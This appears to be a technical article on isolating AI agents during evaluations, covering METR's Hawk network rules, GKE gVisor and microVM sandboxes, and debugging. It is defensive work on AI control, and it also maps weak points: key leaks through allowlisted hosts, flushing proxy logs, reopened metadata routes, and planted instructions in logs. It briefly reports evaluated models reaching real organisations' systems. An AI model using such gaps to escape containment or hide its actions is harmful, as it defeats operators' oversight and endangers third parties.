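Even in a virtual machine, code with open internet access can leak a stolen key or attack other companies' servers. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, writes that isolation without control of outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had given models live internet access, and that the models had got into the systems of three real organisations.

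The operator therefore has to decide separately what each sandbox may reach. Hawk, METR's system for running evaluations of AI agents, shows how much work that can involve. METR is an independent organisation that tests AI models, and its *Inspect Hawk* describes the system as designed for teams that run evaluations regularly and in large numbers. In each evaluation, agents attempt a set of tasks and a program scores the results. Hawk sets up the sandboxes as Kubernetes pods, using the plugin from the UK AI Security Institute's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect*, where Inspect is an open-source framework for evaluations. The rules below come from METR's documentation as of 2 December 2026.

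### Nothing allowed by default

According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a sandbox in Hawk can by default reach only the cluster's DNS service and other containers in the same sandbox. Hawk enforces this with Cilium, which applies network rules to pods. If somebody forgets a setting, a download fails and they find out, whereas an open default could leave a route to the internet that nobody notices.

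Hawk also keeps the keys for the model out of the sandbox. A separate program, the *runner*, runs the agent's loop and calls the model. It uses a short-lived login token to authenticate to a gateway that manages the AI companies' keys. The sandbox has neither a key nor the gateway's address, and Hawk rejects an evaluation whose settings include a key.

The runner has open internet access because it has to reach the gateway and install packages. This arrangement works only if the agent's commands never run there. Inspect's "local" mode would run them there, with access to the runner's files and credentials, and Hawk does not allow it.

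METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two levels, *standard* and *strict*. At standard, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task's author decides what it may reach over the network. At strict, the person who launches the evaluation decides. Strict also removes most of the containers' privileges and runs the containers in a Nitro Sandbox or behind gVisor, depending on the installation.

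Letting the person who launches an evaluation decide on network access helps when other people wrote the tasks, because the launcher may never have read their configuration files. If the launcher allows no internet access and a task is configured to use it, Hawk refuses to start the evaluation. But if the launcher allows a few hosts, that list replaces the task's own, and Hawk drops any host missing from it without an error. The task then starts normally and fails later, when it tries to reach one of the dropped hosts.

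Hawk blocks some addresses at both levels, even for a sandbox with access to the whole internet. The best known is 169.254.169.254, where cloud providers run a metadata service. Programs on a rented machine can use this service to get information about the machine and, in many setups, temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. Google Cloud recommends blocking the address for untrusted code in some configurations because the service can reveal a project's ID and the machine's name and location. Hawk also blocks a similar address where AWS gives credentials to pods, as well as the operator's private network and every other task's sandbox.

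A stronger kernel boundary can let some requests bypass these rules. In a Nitro Sandbox, the guest answers requests for metadata about its location, so they never cross the point on the host where Cilium filters traffic. According to METR's *Security*, Hawk attaches a separate AWS policy that makes the guest refuse them. An operator who moved from containers to Nitro Sandboxes and relied on the same Cilium rules would reopen part of the metadata service. The guest also answers requests for pod credentials, and AWS has no policy that denies those, so Hawk relies on giving the sandbox's account no credentials to hand out.

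Not every product starts from a closed network. Docker's sandboxes for agents block private addresses by default, and an operator can also allow open internet access so that agents can install packages. The block protects the operator's internal services, but it doesn't stop the agent from attacking other organisations or leaking a key.

### Installing one package

Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs at strict, behind gVisor, and uses pip to install a Python package. The launcher has allowed two hosts, pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. On an installation with Hawk's proxy switched on, which is the default with gVisor, the download works like this:

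1. Pip reads a setting that Hawk put in the sandbox and connects to a *proxy*, a program that makes web requests on behalf of others. The proxy runs in its own pod outside the sandbox. Pip gives it the name pypi.org and doesn't look up the address itself.
2. The proxy presents a certificate for pypi.org from an authority that Hawk created for this task. Pip accepts it because another setting tells it to trust that authority. The proxy can now read a request that would normally stay encrypted all the way to PyPI.
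3. The proxy checks that the launcher has allowed that exact host name. It also checks the request's method, which must be GET, HEAD or OPTIONS. These normally ask for data, while a POST request, which normally sends it, would fail.
4. The proxy looks up PyPI's address and refuses to connect if the address is private or reserved. Otherwise, whoever controlled a permitted name could point it at a machine inside the operator's network.
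5. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to PyPI, checks PyPI's real certificate and sends the request.
6. The log entry for the request records the method, host, path, response code and the rule that allowed it.

PyPI's reply gives the package file's location on files.pythonhosted.org, and pip goes through the same steps again. If the launcher had allowed only pypi.org, pip would have found the package and then failed to download it. Hawk accepts no wildcards at strict, so the launcher has to discover every host that a tool uses. A download from Hugging Face, for example, needs two hosts besides hf.co.

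Cloning a repository is harder to allow because Git uses POST requests even when only reading. Hawk makes an exception for GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, so an agent can clone from them but can't push changes. For other sites, the launcher has to write rules that name the permitted methods and paths.

A private repository also needs a key. The proxy can add it to outgoing requests, much as Tracekit Box does, so the agent doesn't need to hold it. The launcher still has to choose the permitted paths carefully, because if one leads to a page that repeats the request's headers in its reply, the agent can read the key there.

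Each task gets its own proxy, and the processor and memory it reserves depend on the isolation technology. With gVisor, a proxy reserves 0.15 of a processor and 512 MiB of memory. On an installation that runs strict in Nitro Sandboxes, the proxy is also a virtual machine, with one processor, 2 GiB of memory and another 768 MiB of overhead. For 100 tasks at once, the proxies would reserve 15 processors and 50 GiB with gVisor, or 100 processors and 275 GiB with Nitro Sandboxes. Unique's sizing guide allows 50 processors for 100 sandboxes, so the Nitro proxies would take twice as many processors as the agents they serve.

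The proxy also causes failures that have nothing to do with the agent's work:

| Program or request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Java clients and ssh | They ignore the proxy settings and can't reach any permitted host |
| Browsers | They keep their own list of trusted authorities, so HTTPS pages fail |
| The version of wget in Alpine Linux | It can't fetch HTTPS pages through the proxy, though curl can |
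| WebSockets, HTTP/2 and gRPC | The proxy doesn't support them |
| A host with only an IPv6 address | The proxy returns an error, because it looks up only IPv4 addresses |
| A large upload that the proxy refuses | Some programs report the failure only after 10 to 20 seconds |

The agent usually sees only a failed connection, so it may try to fix code that already works or conclude that the package server is down. In an evaluation, this lowers the model's score for a reason unrelated to its ability, and the person reading the results may not realise it.

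### Sandboxes with no network card

The host normally filters the traffic leaving a virtual machine's network card. At strict, Hawk by default leaves the card out of most Nitro Sandboxes that need no network. The guest then can't send packets to any network, even if a filtering rule is wrong.

Removing the network card also removes an open port into the Nitro Sandbox. With the card, the runner sends commands and files through that port, and Hawk has to protect it with a network rule and a key. Without the card, the runner goes through Kubernetes. The virtual machine is also smaller, by 128 MiB of memory and up to one processor, because it no longer needs a DNS helper. METR notes that evaluation results from before and after this change aren't directly comparable.

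The guest keeps one connection to the outside, *vsock*, a direct channel to programs on its host. If the operator turns on a setting, Hawk uses this channel for sandboxes that need a network. A small program in the guest forwards each connection over vsock, and the host passes it to the proxy. The virtual machine is then larger than one with a network card, again by 128 MiB and up to one processor. The open-source sandbox airlock uses the same basic design for all its traffic.

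Sending traffic this way makes it easier to control but puts more privileged code on the host, which creates another possible route of escape. Hawk has to run a launcher with root privileges on each host that runs these sandboxes, and a worker process for each sandbox that uses the channel. If the host kernel kills a worker for making a system call that no worker should make, METR tells operators to assume that the sandbox has run code on the host.

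Programs inside the sandbox may notice the missing card in several ways:

- **The clock can drift.** AWS provides no time updates to a guest without a card.
- **Local servers need the right address.** A server has to listen on 127.0.0.1 or 0.0.0.0, because the guest's own host name leads to an address it can't reach.
- **UDP and ping fail.** Vsock carries only TCP connections in Hawk's design, so a program that sends anything else gets the error "Operation not permitted". Name lookups are an exception.
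- **A container can hold only 64 outgoing connections at once.** The limit covers connections to the proxy and to the sandbox's other containers. The next one waits for up to ten seconds and then fails.
- **Every port looks open.** With access to the whole internet, the sandbox's side of the channel accepts a connection before the proxy has contacted the destination, and drops it if the destination refuses. A port scan, which tries many ports to see which ones answer, therefore reports all of them as open. The same thing happens between containers in one sandbox, so a program that waits for a database to start should send it a real query.
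- **Some programs refuse every host.** With access to the whole internet, Hawk answers each name lookup with a stand-in address from a reserved range, even if the host doesn't exist. Programs that reject private or reserved addresses as a safety measure will reject all of these.

These limits are a particular problem for METR because it requires tight network rules for cybersecurity evaluations, whose tasks are the most likely to need a port scan. An agent that scanned correctly would get false results and could fail the task. METR runs such a task either in a separate evaluation where its sandbox keeps the card, or behind gVisor. Ordinary coding tasks should rarely have problems, though they may hit the connection limit when a tool downloads many files at once.

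### How the rules differ between gVisor, Nitro Sandboxes and Kata

Hawk can also run sandboxes in Kata Containers, through an add-on called glovebox that brings its own proxy and three kinds of network. *Lockdown* is for a single container and has no card. *Peer* adds a card that reaches only the sandbox's other containers. *Open* has an ordinary card. The same list of permitted hosts therefore has different effects at strict:

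| | gVisor | Nitro Sandbox | Kata |
|---|---|---|---|
| What checks permitted hosts | Hawk's proxy | Hawk's proxy | Glovebox's proxy on lockdown and peer |
| Uploads to a permitted host | Refused unless the launcher adds a rule | Refused unless the launcher adds a rule | Allowed on lockdown and peer, except pushes to GitHub |
| Access to the whole internet | Possible, with no proxy or request log | The same, unless the launcher asks for Nitro by name | Possible only on open |

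If the launcher does ask for Nitro by name, the proxy carries and logs every connection, or Hawk refuses to start the evaluation.

The second row matters most if a key is stolen. If the launcher allows access to a package index, an agent on Kata's lockdown network can upload a file to it, while an agent behind gVisor can't unless a rule allows the upload. An operator who ranked these options only by their kernel boundary would miss this difference.

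Kata's tighter networks are also slower for shell work, because each program has to wait for glovebox to record its start. With a loop starting programs one after another on half a processor, METR measured about 35 starts a second on lockdown and 410 on open. AgentLens counted a median of 51.6 program launches per tool call in SWE-agent. At those speeds, launching that many programs one at a time would take about 1.5 seconds on lockdown and 0.13 on open. The difference shrinks when programs start in parallel, and it disappeared with 64 loops running at once.

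Glovebox also records all data entering or leaving the virtual machine, including command output and files that the runner copies, and shuts the machine down after about 8 GiB. An agent that installed a 3 GB set of packages three times would lose its sandbox and any work in it. METR advises putting large downloads in the image instead, which leaves the storage systems discussed in the previous section to handle that data.

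### Why Docker settings do not always carry over

Many tasks describe their containers in a Docker Compose file, which Docker uses to start several containers together. A developer may test a task with Docker on a laptop and then run it in Hawk, where the same file can have different effects. At the standard level, Hawk translates the file's network settings into Cilium rules.

Docker normally gives internet access to a container with no network setting, but Hawk doesn't. Adding `network_mode: bridge` turns access on. Docker applies this setting only to the container that has it, while Hawk opens the internet to every container in the sandbox except those set to `network_mode: none`. Suppose the bug-fixing task has one container for the agent and another for a database that should stay offline. If the file puts the database on an internal network and gives the agent `bridge`, Hawk refuses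 to run the task, because it can't use an internal network to keep one container offline while another has internet access.

The setting `none` cuts a container off from the network in both Docker and Hawk. Docker removes the container's network interface, while Hawk normally blocks all its traffic with a rule. METR recommends this setting for a container that holds hidden tests or reference solutions. The runner can still run commands in the container through Kubernetes, so it can score the agent's work without letting the agent see the answers.

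Hawk can also run an evaluation locally with Docker, but its permanent blocks on internal addresses and other tasks' sandboxes don't apply there. The same is true of other sandbox providers, which enforce whatever rules they and the operator have configured. Someone who changes provider can therefore lose these protections without editing the task. A successful test on a laptop is good evidence that the task works, but it provides little information about what the task can reach elsewhere.

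### What an allowlist cannot stop

An *allowlist*, such as the launcher's list of permitted hosts, limits where data can go, but the agent can still send data to a host on the list. Hawk's proxy blocks most uploads, but a single GET request can still carry information, including a whole access key, in its path, its headers or the search terms at the end of the web address.

The danger depends on who can read the requests the host receives. A request to PyPI with a key in its path would mostly expose the key to PyPI's operators. A site where anyone can open an account and see the requests made to their own page would be much riskier, even though each site would be one line in the launcher's list. Allowing a range of addresses is riskier still if one of them belongs to a server that forwards traffic to other sites.

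The operator can reduce the risk by changing the rules during a job. In an example from Vercel, the cloud company that published Tuttle's article, the sandbox can first download its data, then reach only the model's gateway while the agent works. The operator then opens a route to one storage address for the results, and finally blocks all network access. The bug-fixing agent could install its packages first, then run the tests with no internet access. This works less well if the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package.

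An agent may also reach the internet without using its sandbox's network. Some AI companies offer web search and code execution on their own servers, where the operator's network rules have no effect. METR recommends treating these tools as network access and leaving them off in high-risk evaluations. On some installations, Hawk's gateway can reject requests that use them, and requests that give an image's web address instead of the image. The error message omits the strict level and the setting that would lift the restriction, because the model being tested may read it.

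The proxy's log helps show what an agent did, but it may be incomplete. If the proxy can't write the log line for a request, it holds the request back and returns an error. Lines can still disappear later because the archive drops the oldest ones when its buffer is full, so a sandbox could push out earlier evidence by making enough requests.

Before a sensitive evaluation, somebody also has to check that the rules match what the launcher intended. As of December 2026, Hawk had no automatic test that tried to break out of the sandbox before the evaluation began. METR tells operators to generate the final configuration and read the list of permitted hosts. For a sandbox that uses the proxy, that list is in the proxy's own network policy, and the usual place for it is empty. A person who looked only in the usual place could easily conclude that the agent had no internet access.

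For high-risk evaluations, METR recommends that a person also approve or reject the agent's tool calls as it works. The reviewer can catch a harmful request to a permitted host, which the network rules would let through. But the agent has to wait for the reviewer, and the median coding task in a benchmark can involve dozens of calls.

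## Google Kubernetes Engine: compatibility and debugging under gVisor and microVMs

A test suite that passes in an ordinary container may fail or hang in a stronger sandbox, where the usual tools often can't show why. Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's managed Kubernetes service, allows a fairly direct comparison of the two stronger options, gVisor and microVMs, because its GKE Sandbox feature can run a pod in either. The customer chooses with one field in the pod's configuration. The microVMs use Kata Containers with Cloud Hypervisor, the VMM that Depot also uses.

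Google also supports Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for creating and managing agents' sandboxes on any Kubernetes cluster (InfoQ, 2026). These sandboxes are ordinary containers by default, according to Agent Sandbox's *Enabling Kata Containers on GKE*, so an operator who wants stronger isolation has to select gVisor or Kata.

Google Cloud compares the two types in GKE Sandbox as follows:

| | gVisor | MicroVM |
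|---|---|---|
| Start time | Under 200 ms | About 1 to 2 seconds |
| Extra resources per pod | Vary with the workload, from a low base | 0.25 of a processor and 130 MiB of memory |
| Kernel features | Some Linux system calls | A full Linux kernel |
| GPUs | Some NVIDIA models | None |
| Privileged containers | No | Yes, with root access only to the guest |
| Machines | Most types, including Arm | Only types with nested virtualization |

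### How gVisor reads a file

Suppose the bug-fixing agent's test runner opens a small settings file and reads it. In a plain container, the host kernel handles both requests directly. Behind gVisor, they take a longer route:

1. The test runner makes a system call to open the file. gVisor intercepts the call and switches the processor to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry works out which file the path refers to and whether the test runner may open it. If it has no handle for the file, it gets one through the Gofer. Each container has its own Gofer, according to gVisor.
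3. The Sentry adds the open file to its own table, gives the test runner a number for it, and switches back.
4. The test runner makes another system call, to read from that number. The Sentry intercepts it, reads the data from the host with a call of its own, and copies the data into the test runner's memory.
5. The processor switches back to the test runner, which continues as if Linux had answered.

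The switching takes about as long for a ten-byte read as for a one-megabyte read, so programs that make many small requests slow down most. A program that spends a minute calculating hardly slows down.

Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, analysed this overhead in an article published by gVisor (2021). In the version of gVisor they used, which was built on virtualization hardware, each switch between a program and the Sentry required two changes to the processor register that selects the current map of memory. The Sentry also had to return through several of its own functions to reach the code that handles system calls, whereas Linux reaches it almost directly. The engineers concluded that they could reduce this overhead but not eliminate it.

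Whether it matters depends on how often a program makes system calls:

share of processor time lost = system calls per second × extra time per call

If each call took an extra microsecond, a program making 2,000 calls a second would lose 0.2% of its time, and one making 200,000 would lose 20%. Most of Ant's applications made fewer than 200,000. gVisor's article reports that one group, a quarter of Ant's applications, had less than 3% overhead, and that some applications the engineers had optimised ran faster than in ordinary containers. But these were established business applications, and an agent's test suite may behave differently.

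Opening a file can take longer than reading one because it may involve the Gofer as well as the Sentry. In *The True Cost of Containing*, Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked specifically at file opens and at how gVisor's own network code affects throughput. Both matter for agents because installing packages downloads a lot of data and creates many files. If a test suite opens 20,000 small files and each open takes an extra 100 microseconds, the suite would take two seconds longer, even if it read very little from each file.

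gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates costs that follow from the design, such as intercepting calls, from those that better code could reduce. It puts the network code in the latter group, as less efficient than more mature versions. Measurements from 2019 are therefore a poor guide to gVisor's present speed, although the extra steps in a file read remain.

### Current overhead on GKE

Google Cloud gives no test conditions for its start times, but they are close to the medians that Segarra and colleagues measured for gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor. Some gVisor starts in the Segarra tests took more than a second, so operators can't count on 200 ms.

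Agent Sandbox can hide the delay with a warm pool, which supplies a new sandbox in under a second, according to Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox*. By the formula from the Lambda case, a platform that creates ten sandboxes a second would need up to two spare sandboxes with gVisor and 10 to 20 with microVMs.

*gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE* (Kim and Moritz, 2026) reports starting 100,000 gVisor sandboxes in 17.3 seconds across thousands of machines. That is about 5,800 a second overall, but if there were 2,000 machines, each would have started only about three a second. The result is good evidence that Google's system can distribute the work, but weaker evidence that gVisor starts quickly on a busy host.

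The microVM's fixed overhead matters most for small sandboxes. Google Cloud's example agent sandbox reserves a quarter of a processor and 512 MiB of memory. Moving it from a plain container to a microVM would double the processor reservation and add 25% to the memory. For the 4 GiB sandboxes in Unique's sizing guide, the extra memory would be only about 3%. GKE's figure also excludes memory that the guest keeps after the tests finish, which was the problem in the hosting case.

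Some overhead comes from protecting against side-channel attacks. For gVisor, Google uses a Linux feature called core scheduling, which controls which programs can run at the same time on a processor core's two threads. GKE Sandbox also turns off the second thread by default on machines with Intel processors, but the customer still pays for the virtual processors this leaves unused.

Running either type also requires at least one machine without a sandbox, because Google keeps its own system services apart from untrusted code. A large operator would hardly notice the extra machine, but it could be the largest cost for someone with only one or two.

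### A virtual machine inside a rented machine

GKE's machines are virtual machines that Google runs on its own hardware. KVM can't normally run inside them because it needs the processor's virtualization features, which only Google's hypervisor can use. Nested virtualization makes these features available inside the virtual machine, so KVM can run microVMs there.

Nesting adds steps to anything the microVM can't handle alone. When a nested microVM writes to its disk, control passes to Google's hypervisor before KVM, because only that hypervisor has full control of the hardware. Google's hypervisor then resumes the rented machine, where KVM and the VMM handle the request. Resuming the microVM goes through Google's hypervisor again. Memory access can also be slower, because the processor has to translate an address in the microVM into one in the rented machine, and then into one in the physical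 server.

A test that mostly computes should lose little speed, because the guest seldom has to stop. Disk and network traffic are more likely to slow down. Google Cloud's *Use nested VMs with GKE clusters* warns that nested VMs may reduce performance by an amount that depends on the workload's I/O and memory use, and may slow other workloads on the same host. It gives no figures, so operators have to measure the loss themselves.

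The two designs therefore slow down different test suites. If a suite reads the same small files thousands of times, gVisor intercepts every call, while a microVM's guest kernel soon has the files in memory and can answer without involving KVM or Google's hypervisor. Google Cloud lists large numbers of small system calls as a reason to choose microVMs. A database test that keeps forcing data onto the disk slows down a nested microVM more than those cached reads do, because each request has to leave the guest.

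Nested virtualization also limits which machines an operator can rent. In December 2025, Agent Sandbox's instructions for installing Kata on GKE allowed only Intel machines from Google's N2 series, running Ubuntu. The choice has since widened, and Google's examples now include the C3, C4, C4D and N4 series. But customers can't turn on nested virtualization for existing groups of machines, so to move from gVisor to microVMs they usually have to create new machines and move the work to them.

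### What fails to run

gVisor's kernel is more likely than a microVM's to break a project's tests, because it implements only part of Linux. If a container works with runc, the usual program for starting containers, but fails with runsc, gVisor's equivalent, the most likely cause is an incompatibility or a missing feature, according to the gVisor project.

Google Cloud's *Tracing system calls* suggests finding the missing feature by running the program on ordinary Linux under *strace*, which lists each system call the program makes. The operator then looks for calls that the sandbox doesn't support. This is risky for untrusted code, which would run without the sandbox. A microVM is a safer place to run it, because it has its own full kernel. If the tests pass there and fail behind gVisor, the operator has good reason to suspect gVisor, though a difference in timing could also explain the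 failure.

Programs may also behave differently without failing. In an example from Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*, a program that queries the kernel version gets 4.19.0-gvisor, while the host runs 6.12.94. A library that checks the version could switch to an older, slower method, even if gVisor supports the newer one.

MicroVMs have a clear advantage over gVisor on GKE because they support privileged containers, which have nearly full control of the kernel beneath them. Some projects start their own containers during tests and often need this level of access to do it. In a microVM they get root access to the guest, while gVisor on GKE doesn't allow privileged containers.

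GPUs, by contrast, work under gVisor on GKE but not in GKE's microVMs. gVisor on GKE supports only certain NVIDIA models, and only for programs written with CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. It requires particular driver versions and leaves out some features, such as RDMA. Programs still reach NVIDIA's driver, so gVisor doesn't protect against every flaw in it. The microVMs' lack of GPU support is a limit of Google's service and not of Kata, since OpenInfra Foundation's *Kata Containers 4.0 Cements the Project's Role as the Open Source Standard* (2026) quotes an NVIDIA director describing full GPU support in Kata.

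Neither gVisor nor microVMs suit software that needs to inspect the host. In a GKE microVM, a pod configured to use the host's network can't reach anything outside itself. Alibaba Cloud's virtual-machine sandboxes have similar limits, which the company says exist because such settings depend on parts of the host kernel that the workload can't reach from inside the virtual machine. Monitoring programs often use these settings because they normally run in a container and track everything else on the machine.

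Older lists of incompatible features need checking. Tenable's security checklist item *5.10.3 Consider GKE Sandbox for running untrusted workloads* lists monitoring statistics for individual pods and several security settings as incompatible. It also says that GKE Sandbox can't use GPUs, which is no longer true for gVisor.

Changing the sandbox type can also expose information without breaking any tests. Pods running under gVisor can't reach GKE's metadata service on the machine, but pods in a microVM can unless the operator adds a network rule. An operator who switched to microVMs for their stronger boundary could overlook this, much as with Hawk and Nitro Sandboxes.

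### A test suite that hangs

Suppose the agent starts the tests, and after ten minutes they have printed nothing new. The test runner is waiting for output from a helper program. The helper is waiting for a file lock that a process left over from an earlier test still holds. The operator doesn't know this yet, and a network rule or a DNS fault like the one in Lambda's migration could just as easily cause a hang.

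In a plain container, the operator can investigate from the host, where the container's processes look like any others, according to Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research group. Listing the processes with *ps* shows the test runner, the helper and the leftover process. All three are idle in *top*, which shows how busy each process is, so the tests aren't stuck in an endless calculation. Strace shows that the test runner is waiting to read from the helper, and that the helper is waiting for the file lock. Linux's list of locks and their owners shows that the leftover process holds it. None of this requires installing anything in the container.

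An operator with many containers might instead use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel and have them run whenever a chosen event occurs. One tracer on the host can record every file that any container opens, without stopping the containers or attaching to each process.

Under gVisor, ps on the host lists gVisor's own processes, including the Sentry and the Gofer, instead of the three from the tests. Strace and eBPF show the calls gVisor makes to the host kernel. The Sentry handles the wait for the helper, and perhaps the lock too, without making any call that a host tool could connect to the tests. The operator can still see that the sandbox is idle, which rules out an endless calculation but little else.

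gVisor has its own tools for this. According to gVisor, the command `runsc debug --stacks` connects to a running sandbox and prints its *stack traces*, lists of the functions that each part of the program is in the middle of running. The Sentry runs each of the workload's tasks in a separate thread of its own, so the traces could show one task waiting for data and another waiting for a lock. They would name functions in gVisor's code, however, not the line of the test that hung. Someone unfamiliar with gVisor may find them hard to read.

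A record of system calls is easier to interpret. gVisor's *Debugging* explains how to get one by adding settings to Docker's configuration and restarting. The Sentry then logs the workload's calls, much as strace would, and another setting logs network packets. An operator who does this has to start a new sandbox, and the hang may not happen again. gVisor's *Enable/Disable strace from sentry with `runsc debug`* (2019), a request for an easier method, says that logging from the start makes it hard to trace one part of a program "without generating a humongous log file".

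These tools run on the host and need access that an operator using a managed service may not have. Running the same image under gVisor on a separate machine is often the practical alternative, though it may not reproduce a fault that depends on timing.

An operator on the host can see even less of a workload in a microVM. `ps` shows the VMM, which contains the whole guest, and `strace` shows the VMM's requests to KVM and its disk and network activity. An eBPF tracer can count how often the guest stops running but can't identify which program caused each stop. According to Google Cloud, tools that trace network connections through sockets can detect only the microVM's network interfaces. The operator may see that traffic has stopped without learning which program was waiting for it.

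| Tool on the host | Plain container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ps and top | Every test process | gVisor's processes | The VMM |
| strace | The tests' system calls | gVisor's calls to the host | The VMM's calls to the host |
| eBPF tracer | Activity in all containers | gVisor's use of the host kernel | The VMM's disk, network and KVM activity |

Inside the guest, though, debugging is almost normal, because the guest has a full Linux kernel. ps and strace work there as they do in a plain container. Cloudfleet's *Kata Containers* says that `kubectl logs`, which shows a container's output, and `kubectl exec`, which runs a command in it, work as usual with Kata and Cloud Hypervisor. The operator can open a shell in the hung sandbox and find the lock the same way, if the image includes strace. An eBPF tracer also has to run in the guest, and the guest kernel must support eBPF. An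 operator who trimmed the kernel to boot faster may have removed that support.

gVisor also supports `kubectl exec`, and running `ps` inside the sandbox lists the tests' processes from the Sentry's table. With both gVisor and microVMs, the command has to start a new process in the sandbox, so the shell won't open if the tests have used up the memory or the guest kernel has stopped responding. A microVM's serial console can still send the kernel's last messages to the host if the operator left it on, which slows the boot.

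Firecracker without Kata has no equivalent of `kubectl exec`, so the operator has to put a program in the guest that accepts commands, and connect to it over the network or vsock.

A microVM can also appear to hang before anything inside it has started. According to Agent Sandbox's troubleshooting guide, a Kata pod that is stuck while Kubernetes creates its containers is probably on a machine without nested virtualization. In that case there is no guest to inspect, and the problem is in the machine's settings.

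### Collecting logs and crash dumps

The tests' printed output is the easiest evidence to keep. Kubernetes collects it from all three kinds of sandbox, and GKE can send it to Google's logging service. Google Cloud's *Harden workload isolation with GKE Sandbox* recommends turning on logging and monitoring so that gVisor's own messages are saved as well. Both are on by default in new clusters.

gVisor's detailed debugging logs are separate files on the host. If an operator gives them one fixed file name, several sandboxes can write to the same file at once and garble it. A directory, or a file name that includes the sandbox's ID, avoids this. Somebody still has to copy the files elsewhere before the machine goes away, which on a cluster that adds and removes machines automatically may happen within hours.

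A crash is harder to record than a hang. When a program crashes in a plain container, the host kernel can save a *core dump*, a copy of the program's memory, and pass it to a collection program on the host. In a microVM, the guest kernel handles the crash, so the dump stays on the guest's disk unless the operator has arranged to send it out. A crash under gVisor doesn't start the host's collection program either, because the Sentry manages the workload's processes. gVisor has a setting that saves a log when the Sentry itself crashes, but that is a different problem and possibly a sign of an attack.

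Short-lived sandboxes make all of this more urgent. In Google's example for Agent Sandbox, a Python program requests a sandbox, runs a command and prints the output, after which the client library deletes the sandbox. The process list, memory contents, locks and any unsaved files disappear with it. If the operator's program stops waiting for a hung command after ten minutes, the same clean-up can delete the evidence before anyone examines it.

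The simplest remedy is to keep failed sandboxes a little longer. Suppose a platform runs 1,000 sandboxes a day and keeps the 2% that fail for an extra hour each. That adds 20 sandbox-hours a day, or an average of about 0.83 sandboxes running at any time. At 4 GiB per sandbox, the extra memory use would average about 3.3 GiB. The platform also has to keep blocking the network during that hour, because a hostile process in a failed sandbox is still running.

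A snapshot of a hung microVM can preserve much more. The operator could resume several copies and try a different tool on each without disturbing the original. The file lock in the example would still be there. But a hang that involved a remote server might disappear if the resumed copy loses its connection, and the snapshot would also contain any secrets in memory.

### Debugging through the boundary

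Making a sandbox easier to inspect often makes it less isolated, because every debugging channel into it is part of its boundary. Each channel carries commands in, or carries out data that the workload can influence, and the programs at either end may have bugs.

Developers commonly use Kubernetes port-forwarding to reach a test server or a debugger in a pod. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* says that direct forwarding doesn't work with gVisor or Kata, and recommends the Sandbox Router, which receives all requests and sends each to the sandbox named in its header. Google's example runs two copies of the router, which together reserve half a processor and 1 GiB of memory. That is little for a large platform, but the router has a route into every sandbox. Anyone who can reach the router and knows a sandbox's name may be able to send requests to that sandbox, unless the operator adds other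 checks.

An operator might attach a shared storage volume to the sandbox so that logs and core dumps remain after the sandbox is deleted. Google Cloud warns that the drivers for such volumes run outside the sandbox and may have privileged access to the host, so an exploitable flaw in a driver could let an attacker take over the whole machine. Writing logs to standard output avoids the need for a volume, but it doesn't suit a core dump of several gigabytes.

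The evidence may also be false. Google Cloud says that anything reported from inside a sandbox is "untrustworthy, because it could be defective or malicious". A hostile program that controls the guest kernel can hide a process from ps. Log lines can contain control characters that change what appears on the operator's screen. They can also contain planted instructions, which reach another AI agent if the operator gives it the logs to diagnose.

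This affects even the basic check that a pod is in a sandbox. In Agent Sandbox's Kata guide, the operator runs a command inside the pod and compares its kernel version with the host's. Google Cloud prefers to look up the pod's sandbox type in Kubernetes, because the workload can't forge it there. But this shows only the type the operator requested, not whether the runtime behind it is working correctly. It makes sense to do both checks, and to run the one inside the pod on a fresh sandbox before any agent code has run.

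Several remedies reduce the conflict without removing it:

- **Make the tests report their own hangs.** Python can print the stack traces of all its threads after a set time, which would show the line where the test runner is waiting. This uses the normal output channel and works in all three kinds of sandbox. It costs almost nothing, but a hostile program can fake the output, and other languages may need other tools.
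- **Put debugging tools in the image.** Strace adds little to an image of several gigabytes. The agent can use it as well, often before a person knows that anything is wrong.
- **Run a monitor in each microVM.** This recovers the detail that a tracer on the host would lose. If the monitor needs 50 MiB of memory, a host with 20 microVMs would use 1,000 MiB for monitoring instead of 50.
- **Add a privileged debugging container to the microVM's pod.** It has full control of the guest but not of the host. It could also read the files of every other container in the pod, so it doesn't belong in an evaluation where one of them holds hidden tests.
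- **Reproduce the fault in a plain container.** This gives the operator the best view. It also removes the protection, so it calls for a disposable machine with no keys or private data on it.

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much longer debugging takes behind gVisor or in a microVM. A study would have to time engineers on the same faults in each kind of sandbox, and the results would depend heavily on how well they knew the tools. Debugging could still add more cost than some things that are easier to measure. In the hosting example, the memory that microVMs did not return cost $7.02 per 1,000 sessions. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, one extra hour spent on a hung test suite costs as much as that memory does over about 14,000 sessions.

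## Coding agents on a developer's own machine

A developer whose agent can't reach a local test database, or keeps creating files they can't edit, can turn off the sandbox and run the agent with access to their SSH keys and everything else in their home folder. Docker had this risk in mind when it designed Docker Sandboxes, its microVM product for coding agents. According to Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026), "if the sandbox is slow, developers skip it."

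There is little evidence about how often that happens. For *SideKernel*, Dimitrios Prasakis of the Georgia Institute of Technology surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Among those users, 26 were using some kind of sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one. Six of the seven who had stopped said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Of the 35 who had never tried one, 21 had never considered it and four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Friction therefore seems to be a better explanation for why people stop using sandboxes than for why others never try them.

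The sample was small and came from Prasakis's professional network, his university and a startup community in Zurich. A third of the agent users worked in security, so sandboxes are probably less common among developers in general than in the sample.

The 33 current and former users also chose from a list of difficulties. Eight had trouble with ports and networking, eight had to set up their tools and logins again from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow. Boot time, which mattered so much to AWS, may matter less to these developers than the time they spend on configuration.

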